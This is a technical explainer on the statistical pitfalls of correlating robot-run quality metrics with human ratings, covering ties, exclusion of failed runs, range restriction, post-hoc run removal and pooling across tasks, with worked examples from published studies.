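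Tables of critical values for untied data can also mislead. Suppose a metric perfectly separates eight runs, six graded high and two graded low. The coefficient reaches its ceiling of 0.756, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.738 for eight runs, and the t formula gives p = 0.030. But the grades can be arranged in only 28 distinct ways, so the exact p-value is 2/28 = 0.071. If seven of the eight runs had the same grade, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/8 = 0.25, and no metric without ties could reach significance. A lab planning a small study therefore has to consider how the grades will be distributed as well as how many runs it needs.

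The permutation test needs no change for ties, because shuffling the grades, assigning midranks and recomputing ρ each time already accounts for them.

### When every run gets the same score

If a metric gives every run the same score, its ranks have no spread, so the denominator of Pearson's formula is zero and ρ is undefined. The shortcut formula for untied data instead returns 0.5 for any number of runs with untied ratings, because every run gets the middle rank and Σd² is (n³ − n)/12. A spreadsheet that uses the shortcut would therefore report a respectable correlation for a metric that doesn't distinguish between the runs.

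This happened to execution variability, which Valle and colleagues based on repeated queries with the same input. For OpenVLA on all four tasks, and for SpatialVLA on two, the repeated queries gave identical commands, so every run had the same score. The correlation is therefore undefined in those 6 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

Leaving out undefined results usually makes a metric look better than it is. Execution variability has an average ρ of 0.12 over the six combinations where ρ is defined. If the other six count as zero, because the metric could not separate any of their runs, the average halves to 0.06 (both averages recomputed). Valle and colleagues report the undefined results, which the average alone would have hidden, and advise against using the metric.

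The vision-language model that Genua and colleagues compared with their raters also gave tied scores. It scored all 14 successful runs of the can-placing task the same, so its ρ among those runs is undefined. With the one failed run included, its ρ is a seemingly moderate 0.44, about what it would get just for scoring the failure below the successes. A judge that does only this has a ρ of 0.43 if the human ratings are untied and put the failure last, and slightly more if a few of them are tied (recomputed).

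In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that undefined correlations could change the winner of a comparison between translation metrics. The standard method computed a version of Kendall's τ between metric and human scores for about 15 translations of each source sentence, then averaged τ over the sentences where it was defined. On English-to-German, MaTESe averaged 0.281 and Metric-X averaged 0.270. But MaTESe ties about 72% of pairs, and its average covered only 773 sentences, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe.

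They also showed how somebody could exploit this. When they rounded Metric-X's scores into a few wide bins, translations of similar quality often got the same score. Many of the hardest sentences then dropped out of the average, and the correlation rose sharply even though the scores now contained less information.

Counting undefined correlations as zero closes this loophole, but it also penalises a metric for giving equal scores to items that people judged equal or nearly equal. It is fairer to compare metrics only on the tasks where all of them have a defined correlation, and to report how many tasks were undefined for each metric. When the human ratings for a task are constant, the correlation is undefined for every metric, so dropping that task favours none of them.

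### Coefficients that handle ties differently

Midranks are only one way of dealing with ties. The alternatives count pairs of runs, which fall into five kinds. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the ratings put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, $T_m$ the number tied only in the metric, and $T_{hm}$ the number tied in both. Three common measures are then

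$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}},$$

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}.$$

Kendall's τ-b adjusts the denominator for ties. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma excludes every tied pair. Deutsch and colleagues recommend accuracy, the share of pairs that the metric orders as the human ratings do, including pairs that both score as tied.

An example by Deutsch and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. People count 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in six items. Metric A gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it matches all the human ties and reverses only the last pair. Metric B gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it reverses no pair but assigns different scores to the four flawless items. The values of ρ in the table are recomputed.

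| Measure | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ with midranks | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Gamma gives metric B the same score as a perfect metric. The two metrics have nearly equal τ-b, but A scores much higher on accuracy. A also scores higher on Spearman's ρ, though by a smaller margin. Deutsch and colleagues criticise versions of Kendall's τ, which translation researchers mostly use for single texts, and part of that criticism is less serious for ρ.

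Gamma can also be high for a metric that gives most runs the same score, because it leaves out tied pairs. On the can-placing task, the vision-language judge's scores tie 91 of the 105 pairs of runs. If people rated the failed run lowest, the other 14 pairs are all in the right order, and gamma is a perfect 1. Anyone who reports gamma should therefore also report the share of pairs it leaves out.

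τ-b has a ceiling of its own. For six runs with two in each grade, a perfectly ordered metric without ties has C = 12 and $T_h$ = 3, which gives 12/√(15 × 12) = 0.89. That is further from 1 than Spearman's 0.956, so switching from ρ to τ-b doesn't remove the problem.

The way a correlation measure treats ties can change how metrics rank. GEMBA-GPT-4, in which GPT-4 scores translations directly, ties about 70% of pairs on English-to-German. Out of 18 metrics, it came first on τ-b and fifteenth on an older version of τ that counts every tie in the metric as a mistake. MaTESe scored −0.459 on that older version, but breaking its ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15.

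### Letting small differences count as ties

Accuracy has the opposite bias. A metric such as jerk almost never gives two runs the same value, so it almost never matches a tie in the human ratings. Deutsch and colleagues solve this with tie calibration. A program tries every difference between two metric scores as a threshold, treats smaller differences as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

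Six runs might have mean jerks of 1.9, 2.4, 3.1, 3.3, 5.0 and 9.6 m/s³ and human grades of high, high, medium, medium, low and low. Jerk puts all 12 untied pairs in the right order but gives different values to the runs in each of the three tied pairs, so its accuracy is 12/15 = 80%. With a threshold of 0.6 m/s³, the two high runs count as tied, as do the two medium runs, which raises accuracy to 14/15 = 93%. The low runs differ by 4.6 m/s³, and a threshold large enough to tie them would also tie many runs with different grades.

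Calibration can produce inconsistent ties. With a threshold of 0.8, the first run ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 1.2 and do not tie. Calibration also assumes that a given difference means the same thing anywhere on the scale, although Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences and found little change.

A more serious problem for a small robot study is that the program chooses the threshold on the same data it uses to score the metric. With ten runs there are up to 45 possible thresholds, and the best one will look good partly by luck. A permutation test can allow for this if it repeats the calibration after every shuffle. The threshold may also not carry over to new data. For the translation metric BLEURT-20, using a threshold from the previous year's English-to-German data changed accuracy by only about 2%. The thresholds transferred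 poorly on Chinese-to-English, and Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to a rise in the share of tied pairs from 23% to 41%.

Accuracy also needs a baseline. In the English-to-German data, raters gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, so a metric that scored every translation the same would be right 53% of the time. The best metric reached only 60.5%. For SpatialVLA's "pick up" runs, a constant metric would have an accuracy of about 52% (recomputed). Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how well a metric predicts ties and how well it orders the remaining pairs. One leading metric, COMET-22, was much better at predicting ties than at ordering the remaining pairs.

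They acknowledge that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer. They support it with experiments and by pointing out that it avoids the known faults of the alternatives.

### Finer scales and more raters

A lab can also prevent ties by collecting more detailed ratings, most simply with a longer scale, such as the 1-to-10 grades that experts gave in Eval-Actions. But a longer scale helps only if raters can use the extra steps consistently. If one rater's 6 is another's 7, the new distinctions are mostly noise, and ρ treats each as a real difference in rank.

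Martynov and colleagues chose a three-point scale partly because its values (inadequate, acceptable and excellent) have a clear meaning, which leaves less room for interpretation. They also found that three values were enough to rank the models by overall performance. That finding doesn't extend to single texts, because a model's average combines thousands of scores and rarely ties with another model's.

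Martynov and colleagues get detailed ratings by using many criteria instead. They defined 66, of which about 16 apply to a typical text. A robotics lab could do the same by grading smoothness, drops, collisions and final placement separately from 0 to 2. The total would have nine possible values instead of three, and each judgement would remain simple. But the lab would have to decide how much weight to give each criterion, since an unweighted total would count a collision as no worse than a shaky movement.

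Averaging over raters gives finer ratings without changing the scale. Two engineers using three grades can produce five different averages, because a run that one grades high and the other medium falls in between. Valle and colleagues had a third expert settle such disagreements, which gave each run a single grade but lost the information that the run was borderline. Genua and colleagues averaged fifteen raters on a five-point scale, which allows 61 different values.

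Some of those distinctions are due to chance. If one of the fifteen raters changes a score by one point, the average moves by 0.07, which is enough to break a tie between two equally good runs. For the 81 successful runs, Genua and colleagues report a reliability of 0.58 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of all fifteen, so most of the variation in their averages reflects differences between runs. With only two or three raters, many of the broken ties would be accidental.

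If the mix of grades stays the same, adding runs leaves the share of tied pairs about the same. But it makes more arrangements possible, so the exact test can reach smaller p-values.

### Whether a tie means "equal"

How to handle ties depends on what the raters meant by them. If two runs share a grade only because the scale has no finer step, the ratings don't show which run was better, and a metric shouldn't lose credit for separating them. If the raters judged the runs equally good, a metric that ranks one above the other is wrong.

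Many of the ties in the study by Valle and colleagues are probably of the first sort. On "pick up", some hesitation and a single drop both received a medium grade, but nobody asked the engineers whether two such runs were equally good. For the translation scores that Deutsch and colleagues used, expert translators marked the errors in each text. Most ties there were between two texts with no errors, which is much closer to a judgement of equality.

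Navasardyan and colleagues scored pairs of robot runs with their RoboGrade measure and with a simpler score based only on how much of the task the robot completed. The pairs came from RoboArena, a project in which people compare two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which. Among pairs of successful runs that the evaluators had called equal, RoboGrade reproduced 35% of the ties and the progress-only score reproduced 83%.

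The progress-only score did well here because it rarely distinguishes between successful runs. RoboGrade deducts points for retries as well as harm, so it separates many runs that the evaluators rated as tied. But when evaluators did prefer one of two successful runs with equal progress, these deductions raised agreement from 20% to 70%. A lab that judged the two scores only on ties would therefore choose the one that is worse at finding the better run.

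Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the evaluators often gave retries and minor harm little weight when they called two successful runs equal. Some evaluators may instead have missed these events, as the annotators of the 200 pairs sometimes did. A tie caused by an oversight reflects missing information, even though the rater chose "equal".

A lab can tell which explanation applies by showing raters some of the tied pairs again and pointing out the retry or collision. If they still call the runs equal, the metric's penalty is too large for their purposes. If they change their minds, the original tie was a mistake. Letting raters choose between "equally good" and "can't tell" would collect some of this information from the start.

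## What changes when failed runs are removed

Failed runs are a common source of ties, because raters tend to give them all the lowest grade and many metrics score them all near zero. Including them also makes a single correlation reflect both how well the metric separates successes from failures and how well it ranks the successes. A metric can do one without the other, as does the metric of progress toward the goal in the study by Valle and colleagues.

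Many researchers therefore remove the failed runs and compute ρ on only the successful ones. This isolates the second question, but it leaves fewer runs and a narrower range of quality, which both make real agreement harder to detect.

### Ten runs whose successes show no agreement

Suppose a robot attempts a task ten times and fails five times. A metric gives all five failures a score of zero, and raters give all five the lowest grade. The metric ranks the five successes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from worst to best, and the raters rank the same runs 2, 5, 3, 1 and 4. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ for the successes is 0.

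Over all ten runs, ρ is 0.86, with an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.007. The failures share a midrank of 3 on both scales and the successes have ranks 6 to 10, so each run is on the same side of the average rank in both. The metric is related to the ratings, but only because both separate the successful runs from the failed ones, and the lab already had that information from the success labels.

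If only two of the ten runs fail and the eight successes again have zero correlation among themselves, ρ over all ten is 0.49. The correlation is lower only because fewer runs failed. The metric is no worse than before at separating failures from successes or at ranking the successes.

Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, give a formula that explains the pattern. They study data in which many values are exactly zero and the rest vary continuously, as in insurance and weather records, and they split Spearman's ρ into contributions from the zeros and from the positive values. Let f be the share of runs that fail and ρ_s the correlation among the successes. If the metric and the raters both give zero to exactly the failed runs, the formula reduces to

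$$3f(1-f) + (1-f)^3\rho_s.$$

This version doesn't adjust for ties, so its maximum is 1 − f³. When half the runs fail and ρ_s = 0, this version gives 0.75. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025), by the same statisticians, simulates a case with mostly zeros in which the average ρ is 0.35 and the maximum is 0.40.

Dividing by 1 − f³ gives the ρ that ordinary software computes from midranks, apart from a small difference when there are few runs:

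$$\rho_{\text{all}} = w + (1-w)\rho_s, \qquad w = \frac{3f}{3f+(1-f)^2}.$$

The correlation over all runs is therefore a weighted average of 1 and ρ_s, and the weight depends only on the share of failures.

| Share of runs that fail | ρ over all runs if ρ_s = 0 | if ρ_s = 0.5 | if ρ_s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
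| 70% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

When half the runs fail, a metric that orders the successful runs at random gets an overall figure of 0.86, and an excellent metric gets 0.97. With a dozen runs, a lab could not reliably use the overall figure to tell the two metrics apart.

### Why agreement is weaker among successes

Removing the failed runs usually lowers ρ, even for a metric that works equally well on every run. Statisticians call this range restriction. The remaining runs are more alike in quality, but the metric's errors are as large as before, so those errors put a larger share of pairs in the wrong order.

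Suppose a metric's score is the run's quality plus a random error. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.75, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. If the successes alone have half the spread in quality, their correlation is 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.55. In general, if a correlation is r over all runs and the spread shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the new correlation is

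$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

The formula is for Pearson's correlation and assumes a straight-line relation with errors of constant size, so it is only a guide for ρ.

Range restriction also lowers the reliability of the human ratings. In the study by Genua and colleagues, a single rater's reliability was 0.82 over all runs but only 0.58 among the successes. If the raters' errors were equally large in both sets, the spread of true quality among the successes was about 55% of the spread over all runs (recomputed here from the two reliabilities). Averaging over fifteen raters solved most of this problem, but a lab with one rater can't do that.

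The 55% also lets us roughly predict how well the metric proposed by Genua and colleagues correlates with the ratings among the successes. The correlation is 0.81 over all runs, so the formula predicts about 0.60 among the successes, and the reported value is 0.61. The close match is partly luck, because failures form a separate cluster and the relation probably isn't linear. Still, a metric with errors of the same size everywhere would show about the same fall, so the fall from 0.81 to 0.61 doesn't show that this metric is worse at judging successes.

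### Three studies that report both figures

Three studies from November 2026 report correlations calculated both with and without the failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues had one reviewer rank 10 to 15 runs for each of three tasks and averaged the correlations over the tasks. Genua and colleagues used fifteen raters and pooled the runs from their seven tasks.

The largest of the three is *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Eight people rated 800 videos of simulated runs across ten tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the correlations over the tasks. Their score starts at 100 and loses points for seven kinds of error, such as putting an object down in the wrong place or knocking something over. A trained detector checks the video for these errors. The points lost for each error depend on how often it accompanied failure in 4,000 other runs, so the team needed no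 human ratings to set them.

The table also includes older evaluators that the three teams tested for comparison. Robometer and PRM-as-a-Judge estimate task progress from video, and RoboJev estimates the probability that a run succeeded.

| Study | Score | ρ, all runs | ρ, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navasardyan and colleagues | RoboGrade score | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| | Robometer | 0.73 | 0.22 |
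| Genua and colleagues | Proposed metric | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| | PRM-as-a-Judge | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| | Vision-language judge | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Xue and colleagues | BOT-Scale score | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| | PRM-as-a-Judge | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| | RoboJev | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Every score in the table agrees less with human ratings when failed runs are removed, but the three proposed scores keep much more of their agreement than the others. Two teams tested Robometer and two tested PRM-as-a-Judge, and none found a correlation above 0.25 among successful runs. Xue and colleagues point out that Robometer and RoboJev give nearly all successes a score close to the maximum, so their overall correlations mostly reflect the difference between success and failure.

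All three proposed scores also depend directly on whether the run succeeded. RoboGrade starts a run at 5 points if the robot completed the task, and otherwise at 4 times the fraction of steps completed. The metric of Genua and colleagues drops to zero if the objects don't end up where the simulator's success check requires. BOT-Scale deducts at least as many points for an error in a failed run as for the same error in a successful one, and a failed run in which the detector finds none of the seven errors loses about 83 points. This is reasonable for a score that should reflect the whole run, but it means much of the overall correlation comes from the success label. The figures for successful runs alone show what the scores add to that label.

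The formulas above can be used to estimate how much the failed runs raise the correlation. In the 105 runs of Genua and colleagues, 24 are failures. A metric that put all of them at the bottom and ordered the successes at random would have a ρ of about 0.54. If it instead ordered the successes with the reported ρ of 0.61, the predicted ρ over all runs would be 0.82, close to the reported 0.81. By the same calculation, the vision-language judge would have reached 0.56 if it had recognised every failure. Its actual ρ of 0.28 suggests that it also missed many failures.

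Genua and colleagues set that share of failures by picking four successes and one failure for each policy and task where possible. If they had picked equal numbers, the same metric would have had an overall ρ of about 0.94, and with 5% failures, about 0.67 (both recomputed). Overall correlations therefore can't be compared between studies unless the failure rates are similar.

RoboGrade's failed runs have different ranks, so they need another version of the formula. If the metric and the reviewer both rank every success above every failure and there are no ties, then

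$$\rho_{\text{all}} = 3f(1-f) + (1-f)^3\rho_s + f^3\rho_f,$$

where ρ_f is the correlation among the failures. Navasardyan and colleagues report a ρ_f of 0.34. In their full collection, 58% of runs succeed. With the same share in these three tasks, the separation of successes from failures would contribute 0.73, the order of the successes 0.10 and the order of the failures 0.03. The total is close to the reported 0.86, and nearly all of it comes from the first term.

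*BOT-Scale* shows how failed runs can distort a comparison between tasks. On one task, the score had a ρ of 0.79 over 86 runs, 30 of which failed. On another, it had a ρ of 0.33 over 66 runs, none of which failed. When the failed runs are removed, ρ on the first task drops to 0.25, so the score ordered successful runs slightly worse on that task than on the second.

A modest correlation among successes can still be useful. Navasardyan and colleagues trained two policies only on successful runs, the first on runs chosen at random and the second on those with the highest RoboGrade scores. With the smallest training set, the second policy succeeded in 95.9% of test runs, compared with 91.4% for the first, and caused harm in 31.9%, compared with 40.1%. This gain must come from which successful runs were chosen. With four times as much data, it shrank to 1 percentage point for success and about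 2 for harm.

### Success-only results for single tasks

Genua and colleagues also report correlations for each task. Each task had 15 runs, of which 8 to 14 succeeded. The cutoffs in the next table are the exact two-sided 5% values for untied data.

| Task | Successes | Cutoff for successes | Proposed metric, all runs | Proposed metric, successes | Vision-language judge, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
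| Close drawer | 14 | 0.538 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Place can | 14 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.65 | undefined |
| Place sphere | 12 | 0.587 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Poke cube | 12 | 0.587 | 0.81 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| Stack cube | 12 | 0.587 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Insert peg | 9 | 0.700 | 0.85 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| Plug in charger | 8 | 0.738 | 0.93 | 0.87 | −0.62 |

Over all runs, the proposed metric's correlation with human ratings passes the cutoff for 15 runs (0.521) in six of the seven tasks. Among successes alone, it passes in four. Peg insertion had six failures, so a metric that only separated successes from failures would still reach an overall ρ of about 0.77. The proposed metric's 0.85 on that task is therefore weak evidence of how well it orders successful insertions. Its success-only value of 0.44 is also inconclusive, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.86 (recomputed, ignoring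 ties).

The negative values need the same caution. The vision-language judge had a ρ of −0.62 on the charger task, which looks as if it tended to score worse runs higher. Genua and colleagues suggest that the small misalignments separating those runs are hard to see on video. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not a strongly negative one. With only eight runs, however, −0.62 is well short of the significance cutoff (p ≈ 0.1).

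Across the study's five metrics, 34 single-task correlations can be computed from successful runs alone. Ten are negative, but none of these is significant. Eight of the positive correlations are significant, compared with the one or two significant results expected by chance across both directions. These significance counts come from a recount using the cutoffs for untied data. The study therefore gives good evidence that some metrics agree with people on some tasks, but no firm evidence that any metric ranks successful runs in reverse order.

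The RoboGrade figures are averages over three tasks, which makes them a little steadier. If about seven runs per task were successes, the average of three unrelated correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. The correlation of 0.50 among successes is therefore about two standard deviations from zero. That figure also depends on one reviewer's ranking. If that reviewer was about as reliable on successes as a single rater in the study by Genua and colleagues, even a metric that matched the true quality exactly would have correlated with the ranking at only about 0.76.

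### The combined cost of fewer runs and a weaker correlation

Suppose that 9 of a lab's 15 runs succeed, and that the true correlation is 0.8 over all runs but 0.5 among the successes. Removing the failures then reduces power in two ways, because the sample is smaller and the correlation is weaker. The table gives the power of a two-sided test at the 5% level, approximated with Fisher's transformation.

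| True ρ | 15 runs | 9 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 26% |

The lab would almost certainly detect the correlation over all fifteen runs but would probably miss it among the nine successes. It might then conclude that its metric only detects failures, even though the metric's true correlation with quality among the successes is 0.5. With a single rater whose reliability is 0.58, the expected correlation among the successes falls to about 0.38, and the power to detect it falls to about 16%.

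Removing failed runs shrinks the sample most when the policy is weak. In the study by Valle and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded at "put on" in 6 of 500 runs. At that rate, it would take about 2,600 attempts to get the 31 successes needed to detect a true ρ of 0.5 with 80% power. OpenVLA's runs averaged 210 seconds each, so those attempts would take about 150 hours of simulation. π0 succeeded at "pick up" in 32% of its runs and would need about 97 attempts, or a little over six hours. Making 2,600 attempts on a real robot would be impractical, because somebody would have to reset the scene each time.

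A weak policy may also succeed only when the object happens to lie in an easy position. Its success-only subset then contains only easy scenes, while a stronger policy's subset includes hard ones, and this could cause a difference in ρ between the two policies. Researchers can avoid this by comparing policies on scenes where both succeeded, but that leaves even fewer runs.

### When failures hide a real agreement

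Including failed runs makes some good metrics look useless. For example, a robot that never moves gets an excellent smoothness score and the lowest possible human rating.

Suppose a smoothness metric ranks eight successful runs exactly as the raters do, so ρ is 1. The lab then adds two failed runs in which the arm never moved. These tie for best on the metric and for worst in the ratings, and ρ over all ten runs falls to 0.02.

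Valle and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. For each grade of success, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher value on a metric than a randomly chosen failed run. Lower velocity instability is better, so if it is a useful metric, this probability should be well below 0.5.

| Model and task | High-quality successes | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
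| π0, pick up | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| SpatialVLA, pick up | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| OpenVLA, pick up | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SpatialVLA, move near | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| OpenVLA, move near | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

For π0 and SpatialVLA on "pick up", the best successes were usually steadier than the failures. For OpenVLA on "move near", successes of every grade tended to be less steady than the failures. Valle and colleagues report that OpenVLA's failed runs often involved no movement. In many other failures, the robot started moving but got stuck early, and the long motionless stretch that followed lowered the run's average instability.

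Retry counts can mislead in a similar way when successes and failures are ranked together. In the RoboGrade check, ranking runs by fewest retries correlated with the reviewer's ranking at 0.19 over all runs, 0.78 among successes and 0.40 among failures. A robot that drops an object out of reach on its first attempt and stops has no retries, so it ties with a robot that finished cleanly.

Genua and colleagues tested jerk and path length only on successful runs because neither metric measures whether the robot did the task. That is a good reason to leave failed runs out when testing such metrics. They could have given it before seeing any ratings, since it follows from how the metrics work.

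But failed runs also differ in quality, and removing them discards those differences. In the full RoboGrade collection, 61% of failed runs made partial progress, and 91% ended in a state from which the robot could still have finished. A developer whose policy fails most of the time may care more about which failures came close. Among failures, the fraction of steps completed was the best measure in the RoboGrade check, with a ρ of 0.45.

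### Deciding which runs count as successes

A success-only subset depends on accurate success labels. If one failure remains among nine runs and both the metric and the raters rank it last, ρ is 0.30 even when the metric and the ratings are uncorrelated across the other eight. Valle and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the 79 runs that the simulator had wrongly marked as successful.

Even careful people can disagree about what counts as success. When Navasardyan and colleagues compared RoboGrade with the RoboArena evaluators on pairs of one success and one failure, the two agreed 91% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from different definitions of success. For example, an evaluator might count a lift as successful even if the robot then dropped the object, while RoboGrade requires the goal to still be met at the end.

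Genua and colleagues found the opposite problem in 360 recordings of people steering a robot arm. All the runs looked successful on video, but the metric scored 13 of them zero because an object ended up slightly out of place. If success is judged from the video, those 13 runs stay in the success-only subset, where they rank last on the metric and could raise or lower ρ depending on how people rated them. Using the metric's own check instead would remove them. A paper that reports a success-only correlation therefore needs to state who or what decided that a run succeeded.

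### Removing runs after seeing the results

Researchers sometimes remove other runs as well as the failed ones. After finding weak agreement on "move near", Valle and colleagues excluded the runs that graders had marked low because an object had turned, since none of the metrics can detect turning. After the exclusion, 54 of the 58 correlations for the metrics of movement and commands rose, according to a recount from the published tables.

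The rise in ρ is reasonable evidence that orientation caused some of the weak agreement. A smooth run with a turned object gets a good score from the metrics but a low grade from the raters, so removing such runs should raise ρ. Removing only low-graded runs also narrows the range of quality, which would normally lower ρ, so the rise is stronger evidence than it first appears. However, the 58 results are far from independent, because they come from the same runs and many of the metrics are variants of one another.

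Removing failed runs also raised the correlations unevenly. By the cutoff of 0.49 that Valle and colleagues use, 6 of the 20 new correlations for π0 are strong. None of the 19 for SpatialVLA is, and the highest is 0.472. Yet they write that most metrics now showed strong correlation for both models. For OpenVLA, the new correlation for velocity instability, 0.261, would still not be significant if 50 of the 69 runs remained.

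A lab can't use the new correlations to predict how well the metrics will do on other runs. A high or medium grade on "move near" required the object to keep its orientation, so excluding runs where the object turned could only remove low-graded runs. The remaining low-graded runs had other faults, such as hesitation, collisions and repeated drops, which a movement metric has some chance of detecting. The higher correlations therefore describe agreement about movement when orientation isn't a problem. New runs would include turned objects again, so a lab that used the same metrics on them would get the lower agreement.

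The team applied the exclusion only to "move near", although the written criteria for "put on" also require the object to keep its orientation for a high or medium grade. They explain that orientation was not critical in the other tasks. That may be right, but their metrics had done poorly on "move near", and nobody can know whether they would have looked for a similar reason to exclude runs if the metrics had done well.

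Small samples make this kind of search especially risky. Of the six runs ranked earlier by jerk and rating, run A was the smoothest but third in the ratings. Dropping it raises ρ from 0.77 to 0.90. Anyone who watched the video could probably find a reason to drop it, perhaps an odd starting position or a slow approach. Run B may have had the same fault, but nobody would have checked for it because B's ranks already agreed fairly well.

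Valle and colleagues published the correlations both with and without the turned objects, so readers can use whichever fits their purpose. Reporting only the correlations without those objects would have been misleading.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to report separately how well the metric distinguishes successes from failures and how well it ranks the successes. A lab can give the number of successes and failures, the probability that the metric scores a random success above a random failure, and ρ among the successes with its confidence interval. This requires no new runs and lets readers work out how much of an overall correlation comes from the failures. It doesn't make the success-only result more precise, so a lab with nine successes will still have a very wide interval.

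Setting the exclusion rule beforehand protects against removing runs because they spoil the result. The rule should be specific enough for someone else to apply, and it should not depend on the ratings. For "move near", the lab could exclude runs in which the object ends up turned by more than 30 degrees, because the simulator records the object's orientation. It should not exclude runs because the graders marked them low for orientation, since that selects runs by their grade. The lab should apply the rule to every task where the reason for it holds, and publish how many runs it removed. If it thinks of a good rule only after seeing the results, it can test the rule on new runs.

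A lab could keep all the runs, including those with turned objects, in two ways. Graders could give one grade for the movement and another for how the object ended up, and the lab could compare the movement metrics with the first grade. Or the lab could add a rotation penalty to the metric and test the combined score against the original grades. Valle and colleagues propose adding orientation to their metrics in future. Doing so would help users more than excluding runs, since the improved metric could then handle new runs with turned objects.

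The minimum-motion rule that Valle and colleagues suggest deals with the static robot. A program can apply it to the recorded positions without the success label or the ratings, so it also works when a robot runs unsupervised and nobody has judged the outcome. Giving a static run the worst score is usually better than deleting it. In the example with eight successes and two static failures, scoring the static runs this way is enough on its own to raise ρ over all ten runs from 0.02 to 1.

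The threshold for total movement has to suit the task, because pressing a nearby button takes much less movement than carrying a can across a table. It would also miss the robots that started normally and then got stuck. For those runs, the program could leave out motionless stretches when it averages the metric, or give a poor score to any run that stops for several seconds before reaching its goal. Either change creates a new metric, which the lab would have to check against ratings of runs it didn't use to design the change.

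## What happens when tasks and policies are pooled to gain data

A lab with nine successful runs on one task and eight on another can't conclude much from either sample. Labs usually respond by pooling, which means computing one correlation over runs from several tasks, policies or conditions. Genua and colleagues got 81 successful runs this way, although none of their seven tasks had more than 14.

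When tasks or policies are pooled, the correlation partly reflects differences between the groups, so it can be high even when the metric has no relation to the ratings within any group. Runs that share a task, scene or policy also aren't independent, so the usual p-value is too small.

### Two tasks with four runs each

Suppose a lab pools four runs of task A with four runs of task B and ranks all eight from worst (1) to best (8). The table shows two possible outcomes.

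| Case | A: metric | A: rating | B: metric | B: rating | ρ in each task | ρ pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only between tasks | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Agreement only within tasks | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | −0.52 |

In the first case, the metric is useless for choosing between two runs of the same task. The pooled ρ is still 0.76, above the significance cutoff of 0.738 for eight runs, because task B has higher scores and higher ratings. In the second case, the metric orders the runs of each task perfectly, but it gives higher scores to the task with the lower ratings. This could happen with a smoothness metric if one task needs a sharp push that raters don't mind.

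Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, show how the two parts combine. The between-group correlation compares the groups' typical values, and the within-group correlation is the agreement that remains once differences between groups are removed. Approximately,

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} \approx \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{s_x s_y} + \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-s_x)(1-s_y)},$$

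where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the shares of the variation in the metric's ranks and the ratings' ranks that lie between groups. In both examples, each share is 16/21, or 0.76. The first pooled value is therefore 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0, and the second is 0.76 × (−1) + 0.24 × 1.

Tu and colleagues surveyed 1,073 couples at 24 clinics in Mozambique and found that partners' scores for depression, knowledge of HIV and stigma correlated at 0.70 to 0.77 when the clinics were pooled, but only at 0.43 to 0.52 within clinics. One possible reason is that clinics administered the questionnaires differently. People rating robots could cause the same problem by grading one task more generously than another.

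Pooling can also change the sign of a correlation. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) uses data from 11 people who each did four blocks of a visual search test. The correlation between reaction time and accuracy was 0.38 across all 44 blocks (p = 0.01) but −0.41 within people.

A pooled correlation can still be useful when a lab wants to discard every run below a single threshold, whatever the task, because the scores then have to be comparable between tasks. Only the within-task correlation matters when the lab is picking the better of two attempts at the same task.

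### Why the p-value is too small

Five runs with a ρ of 0.9 have an exact p-value of 0.083. If a lab films each run with four cameras and enters every video as a separate row, it has 20 rows and ρ is still 0.9. The t formula then gives a p-value below 0.000001, even though the lab has learned nothing new about the metric.

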